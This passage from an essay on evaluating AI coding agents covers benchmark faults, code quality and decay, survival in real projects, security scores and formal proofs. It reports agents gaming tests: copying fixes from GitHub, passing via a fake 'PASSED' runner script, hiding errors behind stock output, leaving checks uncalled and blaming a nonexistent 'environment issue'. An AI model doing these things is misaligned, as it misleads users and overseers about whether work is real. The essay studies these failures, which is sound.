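One repaired task is to scan the applications on a Mac. If an application's name can't be read, the agent has to use the name of its folder. The folder in the test was called "Sample.app", and some agents reported that name. The test required "Sample" because the human programmer had removed the ending, a step the instructions didn't mention. In Dan and colleagues' earlier runs, every attempt at this task had failed. Once they added the missing detail to the instructions, all five systems they tried succeeded.

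They took care not to make the tasks easier than necessary. They never changed a test to suit the instructions, and they discarded a task if the fault was in its tests. When they changed a flagged task's instructions, a second engineer who had not seen the original task had to solve it from the new instructions alone. Discarding 89 tasks could have raised the score if those tasks were difficult but fair. But even if Opus 5 had failed all 89, it would have solved 638 of the original 731, or 87%.

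Dan and colleagues repaired or discarded 480 tasks in all, about two thirds of the benchmark. That doesn't mean two thirds of the old grades were wrong. For 223 tasks, the only specific change was to the files that control grading, for example so that a script ran only the relevant tests instead of all the project's tests.

Vals AI's score of 97% for Claude Opus 5 on SWE-bench Verified means it failed only about 15 of the 500 tasks. If OpenAI was right that about 82 tasks are faulty, the model must have passed at least 67 of them. It may have guessed some of the details missing from the tasks by following how a project usually names things, but it more likely remembered others. OpenAI had already seen GPT-5.2 solve 31 tasks that its engineers considered almost impossible. The tests for one required an option called `edit_only`, which the task didn't clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning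 shows that it recalled the option from a later version of Django.

OpenAI then tested whether three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had memorized the tasks. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash produced a task's fix, and the line numbers where it belonged, from the task's identification number alone. A model may therefore fail the last few tasks because of errors in the benchmark, or pass them because they were in its training data, so its results on them are not much use for judging how it would handle a new problem.

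Agents can also look up the answers. While preparing the new version of SWE-bench Pro, Dan and colleagues found that one leading model had copied the human fix from GitHub on 351 tasks. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of them. The other 114 should not have counted as passes, but discarding all 351 would have been a larger error than keeping them all. They also showed that, under the old grading setup, an agent could pass without editing any of the project's code, just by replacing the program that runs Python with a script that printed "PASSED".

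### Grading quality along with correctness

If tests miss the faults that maintainers care about, a benchmark can grade those faults separately. Snorkel AI (2026) released Senior SWE-Bench in July with researchers from Princeton and the University of Wisconsin–Madison. It has 100 tasks, half of them public, from 12 open-source projects. In some tasks the agent has to add a new feature, and in others it has to track down a bug or a cause of slow performance.

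The instructions in Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* read like a short message from a colleague. One sample is 549 characters long, compared with 5,888 for a task from SWE-bench Pro. Shorter instructions are more realistic, but they also leave more ways to write a correct solution, so fixed tests would wrongly reject many of them. For new features, another agent therefore writes tests to fit each submitted solution, following a human expert's plan. Snorkel AI checks this process by running it three times on the known correct solution, which must pass every time, and three times with no solution, which must fail every time.

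A solution that passes all the tests counts as a *basic* solve. To count as a *tasteful* solve, it must also meet a list of requirements for the task, avoid unnecessary code, follow the project's conventions and compare reasonably well with an expert's solution. Two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, score the code, and their scores are averaged. Any score above 2 out of 5 is enough, which is not an especially high standard. Snorkel AI chose this threshold by comparing the models' judgments with those of human reviewers.

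The benchmark excludes runs in which an agent gamed the tests, for example by finding the fix on GitHub. Ehrenberg (2026), in *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion*, explains that this originally removed 12 of the 100 tasks from the ranking. Since July 30, each model has made three attempts at every task. This gives it more chances to complete one without gaming the tests, and only five tasks had to be removed. The extra attempts also let Snorkel AI report pass@3 and pass^3.

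Excluding gamed runs from a score, rather than counting them as failures, may affect the top of the current ranking. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 39.3% tasteful solves, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 36.8%. Astra's figure matches 35 successes in 95 tasks, while Opus 5.5's matches 35 in 89, as if six tasks had been dropped from its score. If so, the two models produced the same number of tasteful solutions. Someone choosing between them would want to know what happened on those six tasks, because an agent that cheats on a task at work has not solved it.

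### Whether newer models have closed the gap

All the models on Senior SWE-Bench are newer than those in METR's March study. Its results for four successive models from each of two companies allow a rough comparison across generations. The last column is calculated from the other two:

| Model | Basic solves | Tasteful solves | Share of basic solves that were tasteful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.1% | 16.8% | 41% |
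| GPT-5.5 | 52.6% | 29.5% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 53.7% | 34.7% | 65% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.0% | 36.8% | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46.8% | 18.1% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.2% | 30.5% | 69% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 62.1% | 34.7% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61.8% | 39.3% | 64% |

For OpenAI's models, the gap between the share of solutions that pass the tests and the share that also meet the quality standard has hardly changed, from 24 percentage points for GPT-5.4 to 23 for GPT-6 Astra. But both shares rose, so the gap now represents a smaller fraction of the working solutions. About 60% of the solutions from GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7 that passed the tests fell short on quality, compared with fewer than 40% for the newest two models. Most of the improvement came within one or two generations, and results have gone up and down since then. With about 95 tasks per model, differences of a few points are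 probably due to chance.

So the gap has probably narrowed among recent models, but it is still large. It is harder to say whether the gap is smaller than it was for the models METR studied, because none of those models appears in the table, the tasks are harder and language models judge the solutions. Senior SWE-Bench also has no score for human engineers. METR's maintainers rejected almost a third of the human pull requests, and an engineer who had never seen the expert's solution might fail some of these quality checks too. If human engineers also passed 68% of the time on Senior SWE-Bench, Opus 5.5's 39.3% would be 58% of the human rate.

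Snorkel AI lists a tasteful solve rate of 0% for leading agents on 32 of the 50 public tasks. Some of these tasks may be hard. In others, the judges might be rejecting good solutions that differ from the expert's, and someone would have to read the rejected code to find out. The expert's solution passes, but that doesn't rule out faulty judging, because the human fix also passes the faulty tasks in SWE-bench.

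Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, offer more direct evidence on one quality fault, unnecessary code. They analyzed 7,660 successful patches by 18 recent models and judged the human programmers' patches the same way. On SWE-bench Verified, 11 of the 18 models left less unnecessary code than the humans. The agents' patches were longer, but 61% of the extra changes added tests and 13% added documentation, the two things most often missing from the patches METR read in August 2025. On another benchmark, DeepSWE, most of the extra changes were ordinary code, so the improvement may not apply to every kind of task.

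Acceptance rates from real projects reflect maintainers' actual decisions, but they can be much weaker evidence than a blind review because the person who merges a pull request may also have told the agent to write it. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examines 1,105 pull requests in which agents tried to make software faster. The projects accepted 73% of those from Codex and from Claude Code, but only 30% of those from another agent, Devin. The same person requested and merged the work in 95% of the merged pull requests from Cursor's agent and 84% of those from Claude Code. Many of these people merged it within an hour and left no written comment.

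*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 717 agent pull requests by hand and concluded that whether a pull request was merged or rejected is not enough on its own to judge the agent. Projects close some pull requests for reasons unrelated to the code, and reviewers sometimes repair an agent's work themselves before merging it.

A company can copy METR's design on a small scale to get a better answer for its own code. It could mix 20 pull requests from an agent with 20 from its programmers, remove the names, and ask a maintainer who has seen none of them to accept or refuse each one. The programmers' pull requests serve as a baseline. If the maintainer accepts nine of the agent's and 18 of the programmers', the agent is falling short of the programmers, but if the maintainer accepts nine of each, the refusals reflect the maintainer's standards more than the agent's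 ability. The company could then point out the faults in the agent's refused pull requests and see how many it can fix.

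## Testing whether the program survives further change

A maintainer reviews a pull request once, but the project may keep the code for years, and much of a program's cost comes in those years. Bennet Lientz and Burton Swanson surveyed 487 organizations in the late 1970s and found that programmers there spent about half their time on programs already in use, more often adding to them than repairing them. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) cites Barry Boehm's estimate that maintenance makes up around 70% of a program's total cost.

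Suppose Boehm's figure holds, and an agent writes the first version of a program for free. This saves 30% of the total cost. But if the agent's code costs 43% more to maintain, the remaining 70% rises to about 100% of the original total, which cancels the saving.

In the 1970s Meir Lehman, who had studied the growth of OS/360 (the operating system whose development Brooks managed), proposed that a program in use must keep changing or become steadily less useful. He added that each change makes the program more complex unless somebody works to simplify it. Measuring this requires asking for more changes and seeing what happens, because a test of the finished program can't show it.

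### How SlopCodeBench makes agents extend their own code

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) contains 36 programming problems divided into 196 steps, called checkpoints, with three to eight per problem. At the first checkpoint, the agent gets a specification and an empty folder. At each later one, it gets a new specification and the code it has written so far, but no record of its earlier reasoning. The specifications describe only what the program should do, so the agent chooses the internal design, and it never sees the tests.

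In one problem, the agent builds a tool that searches source code. At the first checkpoint, the tool must search Python files for exact text or a regular expression (a pattern of characters). The quickest solution is a loop that opens every file ending in `.py` and checks it for matches. The second checkpoint adds JavaScript and C++. If the agent kept its languages in a table, it only has to add two rows, but if it assumed Python in several parts of the program, it has to find and change them all.

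The third checkpoint requires support for patterns such as `print($X)`, where `$X` stands for any single piece of code. Regular expressions can't match these reliably. On the line `print(a); log(b)`, a simple one may capture `a); log(b` as `$X`. One that stops at the first closing bracket gets that line right but captures only `f(a` from `print(f(a))`. The tool now needs a parser, which works out the structure of the code, for each of the three languages. The fourth checkpoint adds rules that rewrite the code they find, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java, so any remaining language-specific shortcuts cause trouble again. In one agent's final version, a single 117-line function contained nearly all the decision logic.

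The quick loop wasn't necessarily a mistake. The first specification said Python was the only language, and many good engineers would have written something equally simple. They would probably have reorganized it at the second or third checkpoint, before the shortcuts spread.

### Three ways to count a solved checkpoint

Each checkpoint has core tests, which cover behavior that the specification states or shows, and further hidden tests for error handling and less obvious cases. Every checkpoint after the first also has regression tests, which are all the tests from earlier checkpoints. A *core* solve passes the core tests, an *isolated* solve passes all the new tests, and a *strict* solve also passes the regression tests.

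None of the 15 models that Orlanski and colleagues tested finished a single problem. GPT-5.5 had the highest strict rate, 14.8%, or 29 of the 196 checkpoints. On the leaderboard that Snorkel AI maintains, GPT-6 Astra had reached 69% core, 32% isolated and 16% strict by November 2026. Converting the percentages into checkpoints shows where three of the models fell short:

| Result at a checkpoint | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
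| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passed every test | 29 | 32 | 28 |
| Passed all new tests, failed an old one | 26 | 30 | 30 |
| Passed the core tests, failed another new one | 76 | 74 | 87 |
| Failed a core test | 65 | 60 | 51 |

GPT-6 Astra leads GPT-5.5 by only three checkpoints, and the lead disappears when Astra runs at medium instead of extra-high effort. Over roughly the same period, the best almost-resolved rate on ProgramBench rose about fivefold, although full solves stayed rare there too. Opus 5.5 passed the core tests at 14 more checkpoints than GPT-5.5 but had no more strict solves, so the strict rate alone would not show its progress.

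### Measuring how the code gets worse

Orlanski and colleagues also measured the code itself. Their *erosion* score shows how much of a program's complexity sits in a few overloaded functions. It starts from cyclomatic complexity (CC), which is roughly one plus the number of places where a function chooses between paths. Each function gets a mass:

mass = CC × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the mass of the functions with a CC above 10, divided by the mass of all functions. Suppose a program has one large function with a CC of 20 and 100 lines, for a mass of 20 × √100, or 200, and ten small functions with a mass of 20 each. Its erosion is 200/400, or 0.50. A new feature needs 12 more decisions and 44 more lines. If the agent adds them all to the large function, that function's mass becomes 32 × √144, or 384, and erosion rises to 0.66. If the agent puts them in four new functions instead, erosion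 falls to 0.44.

*Verbosity* is the share of lines that are wasteful or repeated:

verbosity = (lines that match a wasteful pattern or duplicate other code) / (all lines)

The patterns come from 137 rules, and a line that breaks several of them counts once.

Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 built a tool for managing computing resources over eight checkpoints. Its main function grew from 38 lines to 240, and its cyclomatic complexity rose from 13 to 92, which multiplied its mass by about 18. The first version used a standard library to read the user's options, while the last repeated the same pair of branches for each of seven options.

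Orlanski and colleagues compared the agents' code with up to 30 commits from each of 473 human Python projects. Average erosion was 0.68 in the agents' code, twice the 0.34 in the human projects, and average verbosity was 0.44, compared with 0.19. Erosion also grew about five times as fast per step in the agents' code. Erosion rose in only 53% of the human projects, but verbosity rose in 68% of them, not far below the agents' rate.

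The steps aren't equivalent, though, because a checkpoint adds a major feature to a small new program, while many of the human projects were large and well established. A fairer comparison would have programmers work through the same 36 problems under the same time limit, but the study has no such group.

Newer models write less verbose code. GPT-6 Astra's verbosity is 0.16, half of GPT-5.5's and slightly below the human average, but its erosion is higher, at 0.56 against 0.49. The leaderboard's numbers need some care, because it lists the share of GPT-6 Astra's lines that match a wasteful pattern as 0.83. That can't be right if verbosity includes those lines and is only 0.16.

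### Whether better instructions help

Orlanski and colleagues tried two longer prompts on three models. One listed bad habits to avoid, such as oversized functions and needless checks, and the other told the agent to plan before writing. Both improved the code from the start. With the list of bad habits, GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, well below the human average. But the code still got worse from one checkpoint to the next at about the same rate as without the prompts, except for GPT-5.4, whose code improved with the list of bad habits.

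Cleaner code didn't lead to more solved checkpoints. The number that GPT-5.5 strictly solved fell from 29 to 18 when the prompt included the list of bad habits, and the two prompts raised costs by 12% on average. A reviewer who judged the code by its appearance would have preferred the version that solved fewer checkpoints.

*Metrics-in-the-Loop* (2026) reports stronger effects on the same benchmark. A reminder lowered erosion for every model, by 0.13 to 0.38, and feedback on complexity removed nearly all of what remained. Hidden-test results also improved for three models. However, the agents seem to have achieved much of the drop in erosion by splitting long functions into pieces. When the researchers merged functions with a single caller back into that caller, only 8 to 18% of the difference in erosion was left for those three models. Splitting up a function doesn't make it easier to add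 a fourth language to the search tool, though the shorter pieces may be easier to read.

### Decay, scoring rules and unstated requirements

The low strict rate doesn't prove that agents damage their programs as they change them. Suppose an agent gets one unusual error message wrong at the first of five checkpoints and does everything else perfectly. The failed test comes back as a regression test at every later checkpoint, so unless the agent happens to fix the message, it gets no strict solves.

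This effect is large enough to explain the gap between isolated and strict solves. GPT-6 Astra passes all the new tests at 31.6% of checkpoints. If it had that chance independently at each of five checkpoints, and never broke or repaired anything later, its chance of a strict solve would be 31.6% at the first checkpoint, 10% at the second (0.316²), 3.2% at the third, and so on, averaging 9.2%. Its actual strict rate is higher, at 16.3%, probably because its successes cluster in the easier problems.

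Isolated solves don't count the old tests, so they are better for detecting decay. Across the models, the core rate fell from 64.6% at the first checkpoint to 35.5% at the last, and the isolated rate fell from about 26% to about 7%. Either decay or harder tasks could produce this pattern. The last checkpoint of the search tool requires support for three more languages on top of parsing and rewriting, which would be a lot of work even in a well-designed program.

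Erosion hardly predicts failure. Its correlation with the pass rate at the next checkpoint is −0.02, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. The number of lines is a somewhat better predictor, at −0.21. Erosion correlates more clearly with the next checkpoint's cost, at 0.17, but the number of lines again predicts it better, at 0.50. So large programs cost more to change, and agents fail somewhat more often when changing them, but the evidence that badly distributed complexity causes those failures is weak.

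Unstated requirements could account for many of the other failures. At 74 checkpoints, GPT-6 Astra did what the specification explicitly required but failed at least one other new test. Orlanski and colleagues expect agents to work out unusual cases, but OpenAI treated tests of unspecified behavior as faults when it audited SWE-bench Verified. Both positions are reasonable. A good engineer anticipates an empty file or a missing argument but can't guess which of two sensible error messages a customer prefers.

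Orlanski and colleagues revised ambiguous tests and checked that every problem was solvable in principle. But without human scores, we can't tell how many of those 74 checkpoints a careful programmer would have passed. Unstated requirements don't easily explain why results get worse over time, unless the later specifications leave out more.

### The same task in clean code and in the agent's own code

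To separate the effects of code decay from the difficulty of the task, researchers can give an agent the same task twice, once in well-maintained code and once in code the agent has already changed. *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which some publications call by its earlier name, *EvoClaw*, does this with seven open-source projects in five programming languages. It groups each project's past commits into milestones, 98 in total, each of which adds a coherent piece of functionality. In the independent setting, the agent starts every milestone from the human developers' code. In the continuous setting, it starts from whatever it has built so far.

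Scores were above 80% in the independent setting, but the best score in the continuous setting was 38%, from Claude Opus 4.6. On the machine-learning library scikit-learn, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 93.2% to 21.1%. The milestones were the same in both settings, so their difficulty can't explain the drop.

A score of 38% doesn't mean that 62% of the program was broken. The score combines two measures. Recall is the share of the new tests that the agent gets to pass. Precision compares the tests it fixes with the old tests it breaks:

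precision = (fixed + 1) / (fixed + broken + 1)

The score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). A milestone has on average about 17 new tests and 6,218 old ones. An agent that passes all 17 new tests but breaks 17 old ones (less than 0.3% of the old tests) has a precision of 18/35, or 51%, and a score of 68%. This penalty is sensible if the broken tests cover something important, but harsh if they all fail because of a single misspelled name.

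Under a stricter count, which requires every old and new test to pass, the best result was 13.4%. Most of these successes came early, before the agents had many of their own mistakes to build on.

As the work went on, agents kept adding features at a fairly steady pace, though they became somewhat worse at it. But regressions piled up faster than agents repaired them, much as in the last stage of Carlini's compiler project. In Claude Opus 4.6's runs, failures inherited from earlier milestones made up a growing share of all failures. An average score above 80% requires average recall of at least 67%, and the best recall in the continuous setting was 56%.

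This is better evidence of a real maintenance problem than SlopCodeBench's strict rate, but it points to ordinary bugs more than to bad design. Tests can find bugs, and an agent may be able to fix them. Rerunning the old tests after each round of repairs, as Kurtzer's agent did, would show the agent where to look. Running more tests isn't enough, though. GPT 5.2-Codex rarely ran any and had the lowest score, but Gemini 3.1 Pro ran them very often and still did worse than models that ran them moderately often.

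The study may overstate the gap, because the projects are famous and models may remember parts of their history, which probably helps most when the agent is working in the original code. The models also date from early 2026 or before. *SWE-Shift* (2026) provides more recent evidence by changing something relevant to the task while the agent is working on it. All 17 systems did worse, and GPT-6 Astra's success rate fell from 67% to 25%. But these changes come from outside, and an agent could handle them badly while maintaining its own code well.

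### What happens to agents' code in real projects

In real projects, people review code and repair what agents get wrong. Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, studied 182 open-source projects from May 2025 to May 2026. They followed each line that a person or an agent added until a later commit changed or deleted it. Agents' lines were changed or deleted at an 11% higher rate, but the plausible range runs from 15% lower to 45% higher, so there may be no difference.

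The gap was clearer for bug fixes, which had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of human lines within 180 days. After adjusting for project and file type, Xia and Miller found that bug fixes were 49% more frequent for agents' lines, with a range from 5% to 112%. The rate of change for agents' lines relative to human lines was also higher in projects that merged more pull requests without review, by about 6% for every additional 10 percentage points.

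In contrast, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Will It Survive?*, followed 648,959 lines of merged code in 215 projects and found that later commits changed agents' lines at a 17% lower rate than human lines. The difference was statistically significant when every pull request counted equally, but not when every line did.

The choice matters because a few pull requests are enormous. Suppose one pull request adds 10,000 lines that somebody soon reformats, while 99 others add ten lines each that nobody touches. Then 91% of the lines have changed, but only 1% of the pull requests.

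In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman and colleagues repeated their analysis in 88 ways. For agents that worked under a developer's supervision, mostly GitHub Copilot, almost no version showed the code changing sooner than human code. For Devin, which works with less supervision, 15 of 22 versions showed its code changing sooner when the researchers treated every line as independent. Only three did when they accounted for one commit often changing many lines of a project at once.

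They also applied Xia and Miller's design to their own data and likewise found no clear overall difference, but whether agents' code needed more bug fixes depended on how they identified fixes. Simple keyword rules often disagreed with human judgments about which commits were fixes, while language models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. Xia and Miller had used rules for most commits and a language model for unclear ones, and their labels matched a person's almost perfectly in a sample of 100. It is therefore plausible, but not settled, that agents' code needs more bug fixes.

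Counting changed lines is also a poor measure of how hard the changes were. A line may survive because it works, or because it belongs to a feature that nobody uses. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) looked at the state of whole projects instead. It compared 806 projects that had adopted the coding tool Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025, with 1,380 similar projects that had not.

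Their method, difference-in-differences, compares changes over time in the two groups. If complexity rose by 50% in the Cursor projects and by 10% in the others over the same months, the extra rise is the estimated effect of Cursor. This estimate is valid only if the two groups would have changed similarly without Cursor, which is more believable because their trends were similar before adoption.

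In the first month, the Cursor projects added three to five times as many lines as expected, but the gain disappeared after two months. Complexity rose by 41% and automated warnings about possible faults by 30%, and both stayed high. A further analysis suggested that the accumulated complexity and warnings were slowing the projects down. This is what we would expect from Lehman's observation about growing complexity, and it is the strongest sign in these studies that AI-written code can make later work harder.

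The tools in that study are now old. He and colleagues also identified Cursor projects by a settings file, which shows that somebody tried the tool but not how much they used it. Some of the comparison projects probably used other AI tools, which would make the measured effect of Cursor smaller than the effect of using AI at all.

The survival studies show milder problems than the benchmarks, partly because they only include code that a project had accepted, and because people kept working on that code afterwards. In Xia and Miller's data, people made more than half of the bug fixes to agents' lines. Agents in SlopCodeBench work alone, so its results are a better guide to a program that an agent will maintain without human help. The survival studies are more relevant to a team that reviews every change, although most of the agents in them are at least a year old.

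### Trying it on one program

Someone who has a program and the agent that wrote it can run a small version of Deng and colleagues' comparison. They first specify five new, independent features of similar size, each clearly enough that a failed test can't be due to missing instructions. The agent then adds the features one at a time, each in a new session and without knowing what comes next. After each feature, the person reruns all the old tests and notes the cost.

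They then go back to the original program and have the agent add the same features in reverse order. If a feature cost $10 when it came first and $25 when it came fifth, the program has probably become harder to change, since the feature is the same. The difference for one feature could be luck, so it helps to compare the others as well. If costs stay flat but more old tests fail each time, regressions are the main problem. In that case, they should give the failures to the agent before requesting the next feature, to see whether it can repair them without breaking something else.

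## Looking for faults that functional tests do not reach

Rerunning the old tests catches features that stop working, but a feature can work as requested and still be dangerous. Suppose an agent writes a program that unpacks archives and saves each file under the name it has in the archive. The program handles photos and tax records correctly, so it passes its tests. But an archive can contain a file named `../../login-settings`, where each `../` means one folder up. The program will write that file outside the folder the user chose, so someone who sends the user such an archive could overwrite the settings that control who can log in.

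Functional tests check whether a program does what it should when people use it as intended. Attackers, damaged files, heavy load and failing outside services can make it behave in ways these tests don't cover. Failure rates from ordinary use are a poor guide to how a program will hold up against attackers. If only one input in a billion triggers a fault, honest users will probably never notice it, but an attacker who has found that input can trigger the fault every time.

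### Grading the same code for function and for security

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, measured how often agents write code that works but isn't secure. Their benchmark, SusVibes, has 186 tasks from open-source Python projects. Each task starts from a security hole that a human programmer wrote and the project later fixed. To build the task, one agent takes the version of the code from just before the fix and removes the feature that contained the hole. Another agent writes a request for that feature, describing what it should do without mentioning the hole.

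The functional tests come from the code before the fix, and the security tests from the fix. Zhao and colleagues kept a task only if the unfixed code passed the functional tests and failed the security tests, while the fixed code passed both. They also read every security test and rewrote those that accepted only one way of fixing the vulnerability.

The SWE-agent harness had the best functional score when it ran Claude 4 Sonnet. It wrote a working feature for 106 of the 186 tasks (57%), but only 22 of those features (11.8% of all tasks) were also secure. With Gemini 3 Pro, it scored 12.9% on security, although only 37.1% of its features worked.

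In one task, the agent had to write Django's password check, which uses a deliberately slow calculation. When an account has no usable password, the secure version still does a slow calculation before refusing the login, while the agent's version refused at once. Both give the right answer, but with the agent's version an attacker can work out which usernames exist by timing the responses.

These scores don't show that agents write less secure code than people do. A person wrote the original vulnerable code in every task, so the human code would score 100% for function and 0% for security. Ordinary features don't all invite a vulnerability, so an agent's success rate on them is probably higher. Human code also has many vulnerabilities. By November 2, 2026, Anthropic (2026) had used Claude to find and report 5,087 of them in 680 open-source projects, and it knew of patches for 629.

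### What a reminder about security changes

Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, ran a similar test on newer models, using 150 security holes in seven programming languages. Each hole is the basis for three tasks of increasing size: filling in a function, writing a whole file, and rebuilding a larger part of the project. Six models each wrote working code for between 73.6% and 91.3% of the 450 tasks. The best model on security, Claude Fable 5, wrote code that both worked and was secure for 25.1% of them.

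One task asked for a feature that imports data from an archive of YAML files. Kimi K3 used the YAML library's default loader, which creates any kind of object specified in the file, including kinds an attacker can misuse. It wrote 33 checks of its own and fixed a problem with damaged archives. Its code passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the library's safe loader and passed every test.

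Wu and colleagues then added one sentence to every task, asking for code that was secure and free of plausible vulnerabilities. With this reminder, GPT-5.6 Sol produced code that both worked and was secure 46.2% of the time, up from 24.7%, and its functional score fell by only 1.5 points. The model could already avoid many of these vulnerabilities, so a low score without the reminder understates its ability. The reminder raised the rate of working and secure code by 16 to 17 points for two other models, but by only 1.1 points for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

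Such hints helped older models less. Zhao and colleagues gave their agents a general security reminder from the start. Telling Claude 4 Sonnet exactly which type of weakness to avoid raised the number of secure features only from 22 to 28.

Success also depended heavily on the type of weakness. In the runs without a reminder, the six models together succeeded in 34.3% of attempts at tasks about memory safety, which means keeping a program from reading or writing memory it shouldn't. When the task was to avoid revealing private data, they succeeded once in 144 attempts. They did nearly as badly at preventing server-side request forgery, in which an attacker tricks a server into fetching something from inside a company's own network. The reminder barely helped with either of these two weaknesses.

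Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to what each defense requires. Any careful program should check that it stays within its memory, but which data to withhold depends on who will use the program, and that information isn't in the request. Some of these failures therefore resemble those caused by unstated requirements in SWE-bench. A customer who knows that a field must stay private should say so, but the people who most need secure code from an agent often don't know what to ask for.

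A second model can help find what the first one missed. At least one of the six models wrote secure code for 198 of the 450 tasks, compared with 113 for Fable 5 alone. But without the hidden security tests, a customer with six working versions would have to find out which ones were secure.

### A security company's scores for newer models

Endor Labs' *GPT-5.5 sets a new code security record with Cursor, not Codex* describes the company's 200-task benchmark, which builds on SusVibes. Endor Labs sells software security products, so it benefits commercially when people worry about insecure code. Still, its security score of 20.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol is not far from the 24.7% that Wu and colleagues measured.

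Compagna (2026) describes Endor Labs' method in *GPT-6 Astra on Codex*. Each task involves code that was once part of a security fix in a real project. Endor Labs asks the agent to follow good security practice but doesn't tell it about the fix. The agent has one attempt and up to an hour. Its code counts as secure only if it passes both the functional tests and the hidden security tests.

Endor Labs makes two corrections to the scores. It leaves out tasks whose security tests demand details that an agent would almost certainly not guess. It also removes successes in which the agent looked up the original fix or recalled it from training. In September, this affected 38 of Claude Opus 5's results, 17 of Claude Fable 5.1's and none of GPT-6 Astra's. The last column here is calculated from the other two:

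| Model and harness | Working | Working and secure | Share of working code that was secure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 67.6% | 20.1% | 30% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex | 82.1% | 34.1% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 73.7% | 32.4% | 44% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Code | 87.2% | 36.9% | 42% |

As with code quality on Senior SWE-Bench, the gap between the functional and security scores was about the same for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, at roughly 48 percentage points, but the share of working code that was secure rose from 30% to 42%. As recently as April, *Claude Opus 4.7 Sets New Records* (Haynes, 2026) reported the first security score above 20%.

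Some of the differences between models come from the harness. In June, *Claude Fable 5, take two* (Compagna, 2026) reported that Fable 5 had the best security score so far, 29%, in Cursor, after finishing mid-table in Claude Code. Both the newer Claude models in the table ran in Claude Code, so they might also do better in another harness.

### Errors that the user never sees

Agents can also write code that hides failures. The DAPLab at Columbia University used five coding tools to build more than 15 applications, in tests that ran until November 2025. The agents repeatedly suppressed errors to keep an application running.

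One journal application had a button that summarized the day's entry. When the summary failed, the code logged the error in the browser's developer console, which few users open, and the user saw "Generating…" indefinitely. In another case, the agent had used a placeholder instead of asking for the real key to an outside AI service, so every request failed and the application displayed a stock sentence that began "Today was a good day…".

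The stock sentence is the more dangerous of the two, because a tester who tries the button once may think it works. The lab didn't report how often agents suppressed errors, or compare the agents with human programmers, who sometimes suppress errors too. At least two of the five tools ran Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is now more than a year old.

The closest evidence on newer models comes from Wu and colleagues, whose security experts examined 120 failed attempts, 20 from each of six models. GLM-5.3 sometimes wrote security checks that the program never called. DeepSeek-V4-Pro often blamed "an environment issue" when it could have run the project's build scripts to check. Kimi K3's own tests sometimes exposed a security problem, which it dismissed by treating the test as too strict. These habits differ from error suppression, but they also make the code look safer than it is. For Fable 5 and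 GPT-5.6 Sol, the main problem the experts described was vulnerable code copied from memory. The audit covered only failures, so it can't show how common any of these problems are. It remains unclear whether the newest models suppress errors as often as those of 2025 did.

Anyone with an agent-built application can test for this by disconnecting the network, entering a wrong key or filling the disk, and then checking whether the application reports the problem. If the journal application still produces an entry describing a good day, its error handling is at fault.

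Performance under heavy load needs a separate test. In the same audit, many of Qwen3.8-Max's failures involved code that froze or became extremely slow, including routines whose running time grew with the square of the input size. A routine like that might handle 100 records in a hundredth of a second but take almost three hours to handle 100,000.

### How Claude proved that programs cannot crash

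Programmers often search for crashes by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of random or slightly damaged inputs. Google's OSS-Fuzz service fuzzes more than 1,300 open-source projects, yet GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* reports that serious vulnerabilities can survive years of it. Fuzzing can never be complete, because the number of possible inputs of up to 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, and even the fastest computers could try only a negligible share of them.

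A formal proof can cover every possible input by reasoning about the code. Suppose a program copies a name into a 100-byte space, one byte at a time. Before copying each byte, it checks whether it has already copied 100, and stops if it has. So it never writes a 101st byte, however long the name is. A proof about a whole program combines a very large number of reasoning steps like this one, and a separate program, the proof checker, confirms each step.

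In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) that Claude had written such proofs for 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. The libraries already had small test programs for fuzzing, each of which passes its input to part of the library. Claude turned 239 of these fuzz tests into statements to prove. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), each proof shows that the compiled program will exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, on every input smaller than 64 MB. The proof assumes that the program runs on a mathematical model of Linux and a RISC-V processor, which has a relatively simple instruction set.

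Anthropic's work on formally verifying existing software with AI exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, and Claude prepared fixes for them, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report. One bug let certain inputs overflow a block of memory in libexpat, a library that reads XML files.

The proofs total about 180 million lines, far more than anyone could read, but nobody has to read them because the checker rejects any proof with an invalid step. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argued that this makes proofs an ideal job for language models, since a model that writes nonsense just has to try again. Tests that an agent writes for itself have no such checker. The proofs also describe the machine code itself, so they would catch a crash introduced by a faulty compiler.

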